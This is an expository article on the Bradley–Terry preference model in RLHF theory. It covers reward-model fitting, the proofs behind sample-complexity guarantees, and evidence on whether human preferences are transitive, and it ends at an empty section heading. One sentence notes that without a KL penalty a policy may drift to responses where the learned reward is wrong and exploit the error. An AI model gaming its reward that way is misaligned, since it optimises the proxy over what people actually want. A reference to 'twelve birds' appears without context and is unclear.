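# The Bradley–Terry assumption in RLHF theory: how preference data violate it and what happens to the guarantees

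## The Bradley–Terry model and the assumptions behind learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, above all language models, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. Annotators compare outputs, a statistical model turns their comparisons into a numerical score called a reward, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce outputs with a high reward. The statistical model is nearly always the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Most mathematical guarantees for RLHF assume that people choose as this model describes. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption, and much recent theory concerns what happens to the guarantees without it.

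### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic RLHF procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of response y to prompt x.

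To collect the data, developers have the policy produce two responses to a prompt and ask an annotator which is better. The interface may allow a finer answer, such as a point on an eight-point scale from "much better" to "much worse". Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone discards this detail before training and keeps only which response the annotator chose.

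The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x,y) for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Under the Bradley–Terry model each comparison then contributes the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

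A pair adds almost nothing to the loss if the reward model already scores it in the right order with a wide gap, but a pair scored in the wrong order adds more as the gap widens.

In the last step the policy changes so as to maximize

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. π₀ is a reference policy, normally the model from which this step started. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part; the number β sets the price of parting. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the usual reason for the penalty: without it the policy may drift to responses where the learned reward is wrong and exploit the error. Direct preference optimization (DPO),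 a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry formula.

RLHF is only one part of how laboratories train a model after pretraining. Much of this training is now reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. But according to Lambert's book, the Bradley–Terry reward model is still the most common kind when the training signal is a preference.

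### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

Fix a prompt and write P(a,b) for the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b. Under the Bradley–Terry model

P(a,b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

It is often easier to work with the strength w(a) = e^r(a), which turns the formula into w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)). Suppose three responses a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1, or rewards of about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Annotators then prefer a to b and b to c with probability 2/3 each, and a to c with probability 4/5. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves them unchanged. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, and the constant may vary from prompt to prompt.

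The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The probability of choosing a from a set S is w(a) divided by the sum of the strengths in S. A ranking is a series of such choices, in which the annotator picks the best option, removes it, and repeats with the rest until none remain. With the strengths above, an annotator picks a from all three responses with probability 4/7, and produces the ranking a, b, c with probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38.

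Plackett–Luce implies a strong condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and choosing b is the same in every set that contains both. In the example, the ratio is 2 to 1 whether or not c is available. The condition is easy to doubt when some options are nearly identical. Suppose a and b are equally strong, and we add a near copy of b. We would expect b and its copy to split the half of the choices that b used to get. Under Plackett–Luce, each of the three gets a third, so a's share falls from a half to a third. Responses sampled from one language model for the same prompt can easily include near copies.

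Pairwise comparisons alone cannot violate this condition, because there is no third option to add or remove. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) make this point formally in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* and show how combining pairwise choices with choices from larger sets can reveal a violation. If people choose a over d more often than they choose b over d, but choose b more often than a from the set {a, b, c}, no assignment of strengths fits both facts.

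### From handwriting samples to language models

The idea of deriving a scale from comparisons comes from psychology. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered people who compare weights, shades of grey or handwriting specimens. Each item makes an impression that varies between occasions around a typical value, and the observer picks the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the share of judgements favouring one item over another determines the distance between them on the scale.

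Thurstone stated the assumptions this required. One was that the model could be extended from one observer to a group, which was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimen. Another was that the impressions of the two specimens were uncorrelated, although a very fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse. Both problems also arise in RLHF, in nearly the same form.

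*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model's history. Ernst Zermelo wrote down the logistic version for chess in 1928, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice that amounts to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Replacing Thurstone's normal distributions with Gumbel distributions, a bell-like family with a longer tail on one side, also gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry rarely differ much in practice. When P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both two thirds, Thurstone's simplest case predicts about 0.806 for P(a,c), and Bradley–Terry predicts 0.8.

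*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula into deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and said which they preferred. A clip's reward was the sum of the predicted rewards of its moments, and a tie counted as half a vote for each side. The experimenters modified the model by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people still make some mistakes however large the difference between the clips. This caps every predicted probability at 95%, whereas under the unmodified formula it can approach 100%. Researchers kept the pairwise comparisons and the logistic loss for language reward models, commonly in the plain form given above.

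### Four assumptions under one name

A proof that starts from "preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with a reward in our class" usually relies on four assumptions. Each can fail separately, and a remedy for one failure may not help with another.

Preferences are *representable* if some function r reproduces every pairwise probability exactly through σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)). This depends only on the preferences, and r can be arbitrarily complicated. In a lecture, Lambert traces the confidence in a single scalar reward to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that anyone whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximizing the average of a utility function. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. Even if they did, the theorem would not guarantee that preferences are representable, because it concerns a chooser who never wavers, while the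 Bradley–Terry formula fixes how often people waver at each reward gap.

Even when a scalar reward can represent the preferences, the learner searches only a limited set of functions, called the reward class. The true reward is *realizable* if it lies in that class. Theory often uses the linear class, where the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model has computed from the prompt and response. If people care about whether an answer is true and none of the features tracks truth, the class contains no correct reward, however consistent the people are. This is *misspecification*, which means that no reward in the class reproduces the true preference probabilities under the assumed model. The term also covers preferences that no scalar reward fits. A larger network may supply a missing feature, but it cannot fix that second kind of misspecification.

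The assumption that *all annotators share one reward* enters when developers pool the labels. Liu, Shi and Sun note that this assumption is implicit in the standard formula, because the probability of a label does not depend on who gives it. Pooled labels can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each annotator's preferences satisfy it. Suppose half the annotators prefer a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.9, so that under Bradley–Terry they prefer a to c with probability about 0.988. The other half are indifferent among all three. The pooled rates are then 0.7 for a over b, 0.7 for b over c and about 0.744 for a over c, but a Bradley–Terry model with the first two rates requires about 0.845 for a over c.

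Some differences between annotators are compatible with the model, though. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the formula from annotators whose choices are deterministic. Each response has one true utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and always picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, the population follows Bradley–Terry exactly. The model excludes systematic disagreement, as when one group always likes brevity and another always likes detail, because a bias towards brevity raises the scores of all short responses together, so the biases are not independent.

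Finally, a comparison must *not depend on context*. The prompt and the two responses alone must determine the preference probability. It should not matter which response came first on the screen, what else the annotator had just read or how the question was worded. This is in a sense the most basic of the four assumptions, since without it "the probability that people prefer a to b" is not a single number. Showing each pair in random order restores a well-defined average over the two orders, but the averages may not fit any reward.

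### From majority cycles to additive log-odds

Representability is the strongest in a hierarchy of conditions, and results about the model's failure differ considerably depending on which condition they concern.

The weakest assumption is that majority preferences contain no cycles. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, although each annotator is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is exactly tied, a reward function can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. The result concerns only the order of the rewards, so the size of the reward gap need not be related to the size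 of the majority.

Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition. If a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, a must beat c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This holds whenever the probability depends only on distance along a single scale because, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains, the distance from a to c is at least as large as either of the other two distances. Thurstone's simplest case and Bradley–Terry both use such a scale but differ in the curve that turns distance into probability.

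Bradley–Terry also fixes the curve that relates reward differences to preference probabilities. The odds of a against b are P(a,b)/P(b,a), and under the model their logarithm is r(a) − r(b). The log-odds of a against c therefore equal the log-odds of a against b plus those of b against c, so any two of the three probabilities determine the third.

This additivity is equivalent to the product rule

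P(a,b) P(b,c) P(c,a) = P(b,a) P(c,b) P(a,c),

in which the two sides are the probabilities, over three independent comparisons, of going round the cycle in one direction and in the other. To see the equivalence, take all probabilities to lie strictly between 0 and 1 and divide both sides by P(b,a) P(c,b) P(c,a). The result is

[P(a,b)/P(b,a)] × [P(b,c)/P(c,b)] = P(a,c)/P(c,a),

and taking logarithms gives additivity; every step also works backwards. If the rule holds for every triple, a reward is easy to construct. Choose any response o as a reference point and let r(a) be the log-odds of a against o. The log-odds of a against b are then those of a against o plus those of o against b, which is r(a) − r(b), and that is the Bradley–Terry model.

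The gap between the rungs shows up in one example. Keep P(a,b) and P(b,c) at two thirds and vary only P(a,c):

| P(a,c) | No majority cycle | Strong stochastic transitivity | Additive log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | no | no | no |
| 0.55 | yes | no | no |
| 0.70 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.80 | yes | yes | yes |

At 0.70 the preferences are transitive even in the strong sense, but the product rule fails because its two sides are about 0.133 and 0.078. A scalar reward still orders the three responses correctly, and a different curve would reproduce the probabilities exactly, so only the logistic shape is wrong. At 1/3, the case of the three groups above, no combination of scalar reward and curve can reproduce the probabilities. A test that rejects Bradley–Terry is therefore of little use until we know which of these failures caused the rejection.

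Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that when data exist for only some pairs, checking triples is not enough. The product of the choice rates must be the same in both directions around every closed loop of comparisons, whatever its length. If the comparisons form no loop, no data can contradict the model. Ordinary RLHF data are close to this case because, as Sun and colleagues point out, each response typically appears in only one comparison. For any true choice rates on such isolated pairs, some reward function reproduces them. The constraint on the fit comes from the reward class, which forces similar responses to have similar scores and so links responses that no annotator compared.

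## How a standard RLHF guarantee is proved and where it uses the model

An RLHF guarantee usually bounds how much less true reward the learned policy earns than the best policy. The bound holds with high probability and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved an early bound of this kind for a fixed set of comparisons. The proof is short, and later proofs mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model at the same points.

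### What the theorem assumes

Each of the n comparisons consists of a prompt x, two responses a and b, and a label c, which is 1 if the annotator preferred a and 0 otherwise. The true reward is linear:

r*(x,y) = θ* · φ(x,y).

Here φ(x,y) is the vector of d features and θ* is the vector of their weights. The learner knows the features and must find the weights. In practice, this would mean training only the final layer of the reward model. Zhu and colleagues note, however, that OpenAI could also train the features when it built InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The features and weights are bounded in size, so no two rewards differ by more than some number B.

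Let z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,b) be the difference between the two responses' features. The theorem assumes that the annotator prefers a with probability σ(θ* · z). This formula contains all four assumptions of the previous section, with the linear functions of φ as the reward class.

The learned policy gives one response to each prompt. Its loss is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response it gives, averaged over prompts. This version of the problem has no KL penalty.

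### Fitting the weights

The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which gives an estimate θ̂. With a linear reward, this is logistic regression on the feature differences z, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. The estimate θ̂ will be close to θ* if the loss function curves upwards steeply enough and its gradient at θ* is small.

The curvature depends on the slope of the logistic function, σ′(t) = 1/(2 + e^t + e^(−t)). This slope is 1/4 at t = 0 and falls as t moves away from zero. Since reward differences never exceed B, the slope is always at least

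γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

The curvature in any direction is therefore at least γ times the average squared size of the feature differences in that direction. This calculation does not use the labels, so the bound holds no matter how the annotators choose.

The gradient does depend on the labels. At θ* it is minus the average, over the comparisons, of

(c − σ(θ* · z)) z.

Under the Bradley–Terry model σ(θ* · z) is exactly the probability that c = 1, so the bracket has mean zero. The random errors largely cancel, and the gradient shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The fitted weights have a loss no higher than that of θ*, because θ* is one of the candidates. A surface that is nearly flat at θ* and curves upwards must have its lowest point nearby, so with probability at least 1 − δ

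distance(θ̂, θ*) ≤ C · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a universal constant. The distance between two sets of weights is the root-mean-square difference between the reward gaps they assign to the compared pairs.

If annotators instead prefer a with some other probability p, the bracket has mean p − σ(θ* · z), and collecting more data does not remove it. For example, when the true rewards of two responses differ by 2, plain Bradley–Terry predicts that annotators choose the better one 88.1% of the time. Annotators who answer at random one time in ten, the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model, choose it only 84.3% of the time. Such comparisons therefore all push the fit in the same direction, by 0.038 on average.

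In that example, a true reward exists, although the estimate misses it. When preferences contain a cycle, or the true reward is not linear in the features, there is no θ* at which to evaluate the gradient. Maximum likelihood still returns weights, but they do not reproduce the preference probabilities.

The argument extends to rankings of K responses under the Plackett–Luce model. One estimator maximizes the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Zhu and colleagues proved that both converge, and in simulations with K = 4 and K = 9 the whole-ranking estimator had the smaller error. But it requires a stronger assumption, that independence of irrelevant alternatives holds at every stage of the ranking, whereas splitting requires only that the rate at which one response ranks above another follows Bradley–Terry.

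### The confidence set and the pessimistic policy

Accurate rewards on the compared pairs do not ensure a good policy, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses to one prompt, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the second with the third. The second response wins that single comparison with probability about 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood overrates the first two responses, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks one of them, whose true reward is at least 1 below the best. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

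Their remedy is *pessimism*, which means judging a policy by the lowest value still plausible given the data. The learner forms a confidence set of all weights whose distance from θ̂ is within the bound above. For each policy, it finds the lowest average reward under any weights in the set, and it picks the policy whose lowest average reward is highest. In the example, one comparison leaves the rewards of the first two responses very uncertain, so their pessimistic values are low.

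With enough data, the pessimistic learner picks the fourth response, even though no annotator has compared it with any other. Its features equal the first response's features minus the second's, so the learner can estimate its reward accurately from the n − 1 comparisons of those two. This inference relies on the true reward being linear in the features. If it were not, comparing the first response with the second might provide no information about the fourth.

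To bound the loss, write V(π) for the true average reward of a policy, V₋(π) for its pessimistic value, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the learned one. The loss V(π*) − V(π̂) is the sum of three differences:

- V(π*) − V₋(π*), which is at most the uncertainty about the best policy;
- V₋(π*) − V₋(π̂), which is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value;
- V₋(π̂) − V(π̂), which is at most zero if θ* is in the confidence set, because the minimum over the set cannot exceed the value at θ*.

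The proof uses the zero-mean gradient to show that θ* is in the confidence set. With the annotators who sometimes answer at random, the fitted reward difference converges to about 1.68 instead of 2. After about 280 comparisons of that pair, a 95% confidence interval centred on 1.68 no longer includes 2. The theorem's confidence set is wider, but it also shrinks towards the wrong value and eventually excludes θ*.

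V₋(π̂) is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower estimate, and the last difference can be positive. Its size depends on how well the comparisons represent the learned policy's responses, but the theorem assumes good data only for the best policy. A wrong model can therefore cause the largest errors where there is the least data, which is where pessimism was supposed to help.

Exact pessimism is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The difficulty remains, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes achieving sufficient conservatism as a primary challenge of learning from fixed preference data.

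### The bound and its factors

When the feature differences span every direction, the result is

loss ≤ C · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u).

Otherwise the theorem adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, and the rate stays the same. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It depends on the number of features d because each feature has a weight to estimate. The permitted probability that the bound fails is δ.

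The last factor measures *coverage*. Σ is the average of z zᵀ over the comparisons, and u is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses minus a reference vector v that the analyst may choose. Coverage is good, and the factor is small, when the compared pairs often differ in the direction u. If u has length 1 and only one pair in a hundred differs in that direction, by one unit, the factor is 10. The reference vector is needed because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. If the two responses compared have features (1,1) and (1,0), the data contain no information about the first feature, and without v the factor for the first response would be infinite. Setting v to (1,0) reduces it to 1.

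Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor. But rewards stay within fixed limits in their hard examples, so the proof does not show that the dependence on B is unavoidable.

The bound grows quickly with B. Raising B from 2 to 5 lowers the smallest slope γ from about 0.105 to about 0.0066, which makes the bound almost 16 times larger. Keeping the bound at its old value takes about 250 times as many comparisons. The slope shrinks because the logistic curve flattens as preferences approach unanimity. Reward differences of 4 and 5 correspond to preference rates of 98.2% and 99.3%, and it takes many labels to tell these apart.

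A flat curve also magnifies any error in its assumed shape. At a reward difference of 5, lowering the preference rate by half a percentage point lowers the inferred difference by more than half a unit. For sampling error, the bound is a worst case, because γ is the slope at the most lopsided pair the assumptions allow, and most pairs in a data set may have much smaller reward differences.

### General reward classes

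A linear reward on fixed features is a poor description of a reward model in which every layer is trainable. Zhu and colleagues give a version for nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this limitation with a different confidence set. It consists of every reward in the class whose log-likelihood on the data comes within a fixed allowance of the best. A pessimistic policy chosen with this set satisfies

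loss ≤ √(c · K² · κ² · log(N/δ)/n).

Here c is a constant, and κ is the inverse of the smallest slope, or 1/γ in the logistic case. N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the reward class closely, which measures the size of the class. For a linear class, log N is roughly d times a logarithm, which gives the result of Zhu and colleagues with a few extra logarithmic factors.

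The coverage term K is the largest ratio, over all rewards in the class, of a reward's error on the policy of interest to its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. Enlarging the class can raise K but never lower it, so a larger class makes realizability more plausible but requires better data. If the class contains every possible function, the comparisons must include every response the policy gives, and K can reach the square root of the largest ratio of how often the policy produces a response to how often the data does.

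Realizability is an explicit assumption here, and the proof uses it to show that the true reward r* belongs to the confidence set. Let P_r(c) be the probability that a candidate reward r gives to a label c. If labels really come from r*, the average likelihood ratio on a single comparison is

Σ P_r*(c) · P_r(c)/P_r*(c) = Σ P_r(c) = 1,

where the sums run over the two possible labels. The ratio for n independent comparisons also averages 1, so it is rarely large. A wrong candidate beats the truth by more than log(1/δ) in log-likelihood with probability at most δ, and a slightly larger allowance covers the whole class at once.

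The cancellation fails when labels follow any other distribution. The average ratio can then exceed 1, and the product over n comparisons can grow exponentially. With the annotators who sometimes answer at random, a candidate with a reward difference of 1.68 fits the labels better than the true difference of 2. The log-likelihood of the true reward drops below the candidate's by about 6.4 for every thousand comparisons, while the allowance grows at most logarithmically for a linear class, so the set eventually excludes r*.

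Zhan and colleagues let the curve from reward difference to preference probability take forms other than the logistic, such as Thurstone's normal curve, as long as it is increasing and the learner knows it. In principle, their guarantee can therefore cover preferences that fit a single scale but not the logistic curve, if the right curve is known. It still excludes cyclic preferences.

They also show that data covering each part of a response are not enough to identify the best response. Suppose a response consists of two choices between A and B, and the data contain only AB and BA. One reward function gives a point for every A, and another gives a point for every B. Both give AB and BA exactly one point, so the comparisons cannot distinguish the two functions, even though every individual choice appears in the data and Bradley–Terry holds exactly. The best response is AA under the first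 function and BB under the second. If reward accumulates over many steps, the largest possible difference in reward between two responses also grows with the number of steps, and κ can grow exponentially.

### The assumption in recent theorems

The Bradley–Terry model is still standard. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the assumption that preferences depend only on reward differences as standard. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe that most theoretical work concerns the Bradley–Terry case. They drop pessimism but keep the model. Their learner fits a reward by maximum likelihood and uses the optimal policy for that reward, without a confidence set.

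This works because their objective includes the KL penalty. Let η = 1/β, where β is the price of departing from the reference policy π₀, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for any such reward multiplies each probability under π₀ by a factor between e^(−η) and e^η. No candidate policy can concentrate on responses that π₀ almost never gives, so data that cover π₀ cover all the candidates reasonably well. For a finite, realizable reward class, the loss, now measured with the penalty included, is at most ε once the number of comparisons reaches

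6η · e^(2η+1) · K₀ · log(N/δ)/ε,

where N is the number of rewards in the class and K₀ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from π₀. Cutting ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many comparisons, against a hundred times in the earlier bounds. With fresh comparisons in every round, the total loss over T rounds grows only as log T.

The drawback is the exponential dependence on η. The term 6η · e^(2η+1) is about 120 at η = 1, the value Wu and colleagues used in their simulations, but about 8 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.1 (η = 10). For weak penalties, the theorem therefore establishes a rate but gives no usable sample size. In the simulations, with linear models and six possible responses, greedy sampling did about as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, though its total loss was slightly higher.

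Without the confidence set, the proof still depends on Bradley–Terry because it requires the fitted reward to approach the true one. It again explicitly assumes realizability.

### Guarantees without a reward

Some recent theorems replace the reward with a general preference model, a function P(x,a,b) that directly gives the probability of preferring a to b. Wu and colleagues prove a second pair of results in this setting. They cite earlier results by Wang and colleagues (2023), who did not include a KL penalty, and by Ye and colleagues (2024), who did but obtained slower rates.

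If no reward represents the preferences, "nearly the highest reward" has no meaning, so these theorems use a different goal. They treat the choice of policy as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the one whose response is preferred wins. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, define as a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. In the earlier cycle of a, b and c with majorities of two thirds, the equilibrium policy without a penalty gives each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any opponent. A policy that always gave a would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always gave c.

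Wu and colleagues guarantee a policy that comes within ε of this standard against its worst opponent, after adjusting for both players' KL penalties. The guarantee concerns win rates, which don't measure how much better the winning response is. Under a general preference model, the required number of comparisons again grows as 1/ε, but the factor that depends on η is much larger, about 95,000 at η = 1 instead of 120. Both figures come from upper bounds, so the actual increase in required comparisons may be smaller.

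The general theorems also assume realizability, now meaning that the true preference function P belongs to the class the learner searches. They allow cyclic preferences and disagreement among annotators, as long as the pooled probability for each pair is fixed. Presentation order or a third option can still change that probability and violate the condition.

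## What human comparison data show about transitivity and disagreement

### What a data set must contain to test the model

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's criterion implies that only comparisons that form a loop can contradict the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose annotators compare a with b, b with c, and c with d. We can set r(a) to zero, then choose r(b) to match the first preference rate, r(c) to match the second and r(d) to match the third. As long as no rate is exactly 0 or 1, the model fits perfectly, whatever the annotators prefer. Comparing d with a can contradict the model, because the first three rates already determine its prediction for that pair.

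More generally, m responses linked by comparisons have m − 1 free rewards, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the predicted preferences. If annotators have compared E different pairs, that leaves E − m + 1 testable predictions. Comparing all six pairs among four responses gives three such predictions. A data set with one pair per prompt gives none, however many prompts it covers.

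Some developers ask annotators to rank several responses or score each one, then derive pairwise preferences from the answers. Pairs derived from one person's ranking can never form a cycle, even if that person's separate judgements of each pair would have. Finding cycles in one person's preferences therefore requires separate judgements of every pair in the cycle.

### How many cycles noise produces

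Votes can form a cycle by chance even when the underlying preferences don't. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one vote, the votes can come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, so a quarter of such triples cycle by chance. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) extends this count to annotators who may also declare a tie. Only 13 of the 27 possible patterns are then transitive, so random answers are transitive 48% of the time.

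Cycles remain common even when the responses differ in quality and Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If annotators prefer a to b and b to c with probability 0.7 each, the model implies that they prefer a to c with probability 0.845. Three independent votes, one on each pair, then produce the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845. Each probability is about 0.076, so roughly 15% of such triples cycle.

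The product rule makes the two products equal, so Bradley–Terry allows cycles but requires each one to be as frequent as its reverse. In the earlier example of three equal groups whose rankings produce a majority cycle, if each pair gets one vote from a randomly chosen annotator, the votes form a cycle in one direction about 30% of the time and in the other about 4%. A count of cycles that ignores their direction can miss this difference.

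Taking the majority of several votes reduces noise, but slowly when annotators are almost evenly split. If they prefer a to b 55% of the time, the majority of 21 votes still favours b in about a third of samples.

### Transitivity within individuals

Psychologists have looked for individual intransitivity mostly in choices between gambles. In the best-known study, *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Neighbouring gambles had such similar chances that people might ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. When comparing the two extremes, they might instead choose the better chance. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to intransitivity, and gave each of them every pair 20 times, with other choices in between. Some participants' majority choices formed cycles, and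 Tversky concluded that individuals could be intransitive.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, disputed that conclusion and reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies. Their main objection was that a person whose preferences are transitive at every moment can still produce a majority cycle over time. They imagine a professor who always meets a student at the nearer of two places. The professor teaches in a different building on each of three days. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on the first day, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Over many weeks the professor chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, even though the professor's preferences are transitive on every day. The three days correspond to the three groups of annotators in the earlier example.

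Their alternative test asks whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choice rates. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z must, if consistent, prefer x to z. The first two preferences occur together with probability at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1, so every mixture of rankings satisfies

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

For up to five options, these inequalities are also sufficient, so if a set of rates satisfies them, some mixture of rankings reproduces those rates. The professor's rates satisfy them. Rates of 0.9 for x over y, 0.9 for y over z and 0.7 for x over z violate them despite containing no majority cycle, because any mixture of rankings with the first two rates must have a rate of at least 0.8 for x over z.

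Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice rates that broke at least one inequality, but sampling error could explain the violations for all but one of them. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 data sets that pooled choices across people and found four significant violations, about as many as a 5% test would produce by chance. They put little weight on the pooled results because some of the experiments let participants revise earlier answers, so the choices may not have been independent.

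They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. One student violated the inequalities significantly in both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did in the set with other prizes. Counting cycles would have been misleading, because one student produced 55 cyclic triples among the 200 examined, slightly more than random choice would give, and still passed the test. The student who failed it produced only 29 in one of the sets.

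The evidence is mixed. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky's conclusion over the alternatives it considered, which did not include mixtures of rankings. In another experiment, four of the twelve birds violated the inequalities significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same human data. Their test can also miss real violations. In simulations with 20 repetitions per pair, it rejected about 77% of data sets generated from randomly chosen violations, and it would presumably detect small violations less often.

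Still, studies have found no unambiguous evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences, at least between simple gambles. This only weakly supports Bradley–Terry, because it requires more than transitivity. If a person chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, a mixture of transitive rankings allows them to choose x over z anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time, while Bradley–Terry requires 98.8%. The finding also may not apply to long texts, which differ in many more ways than gambles that vary only in the prize and the chance of winning it.

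### Transitivity across a crowd

Reading tasks are closer to RLHF. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) asked crowd workers which of two web documents was more relevant to a search query. There were twelve queries with twelve documents each. For every query, workers judged all 66 pairs of documents, so all 220 triples could be checked for transitivity. At least three workers judged each pair, and the result was decided by a vote weighted by their accuracy. A single worker was unlikely to have judged all three pairs in a triple, so the experiment tested whether the crowd's combined preferences were transitive.

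When workers had to choose one document, 96% of triples were transitive, with a range from 91% to 100% across queries. When they could also call the documents equivalent, the figure fell to 75%. Nearly all of the failures involved ties:

| Aggregated judgements in the triple | Share transitive |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 96% |
| Ties allowed, no tie in the triple | 98% |
| Ties allowed, one tie | 90% |
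| Ties allowed, two or three ties | 32% |

Chance explains only part of the contrast between the two formats. Amidei suggests it as an explanation because random answers are transitive 75% of the time with forced choices and 48% of the time when ties are allowed. But the formats still differ after adjusting for chance. Forced choices cover 84% of the distance from chance to perfect transitivity, and choices with ties cover about 52%.

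Transitivity failures among ties can still be consistent with a single scale of quality, though. Suppose workers call two documents equivalent whenever their rewards differ by less than 0.5. If three documents have rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, workers will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefer the first to the third. This breaks transitivity even though the rewards order all three documents. Developers who discard ties or turn them into half-votes remove these failures and lose the information in them.

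The 96% is probably higher than it would be for responses to a chat prompt. Hui and Berberich chose four documents from each of three levels of relevance, so many pairs were easy to judge. They also excluded workers who got fewer than 70% of test questions right, based on answers implied by trained judges' grades. This removes careless workers, but also people who consistently judge by a different standard. However, noise could account for a good part of the 4% of triples that failed. For each query, 12 of the 220 triples came from a single level of relevance, and random choices on those triples alone would make 1.4% of all triples cyclic.

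### Formal tests of Bradley–Terry

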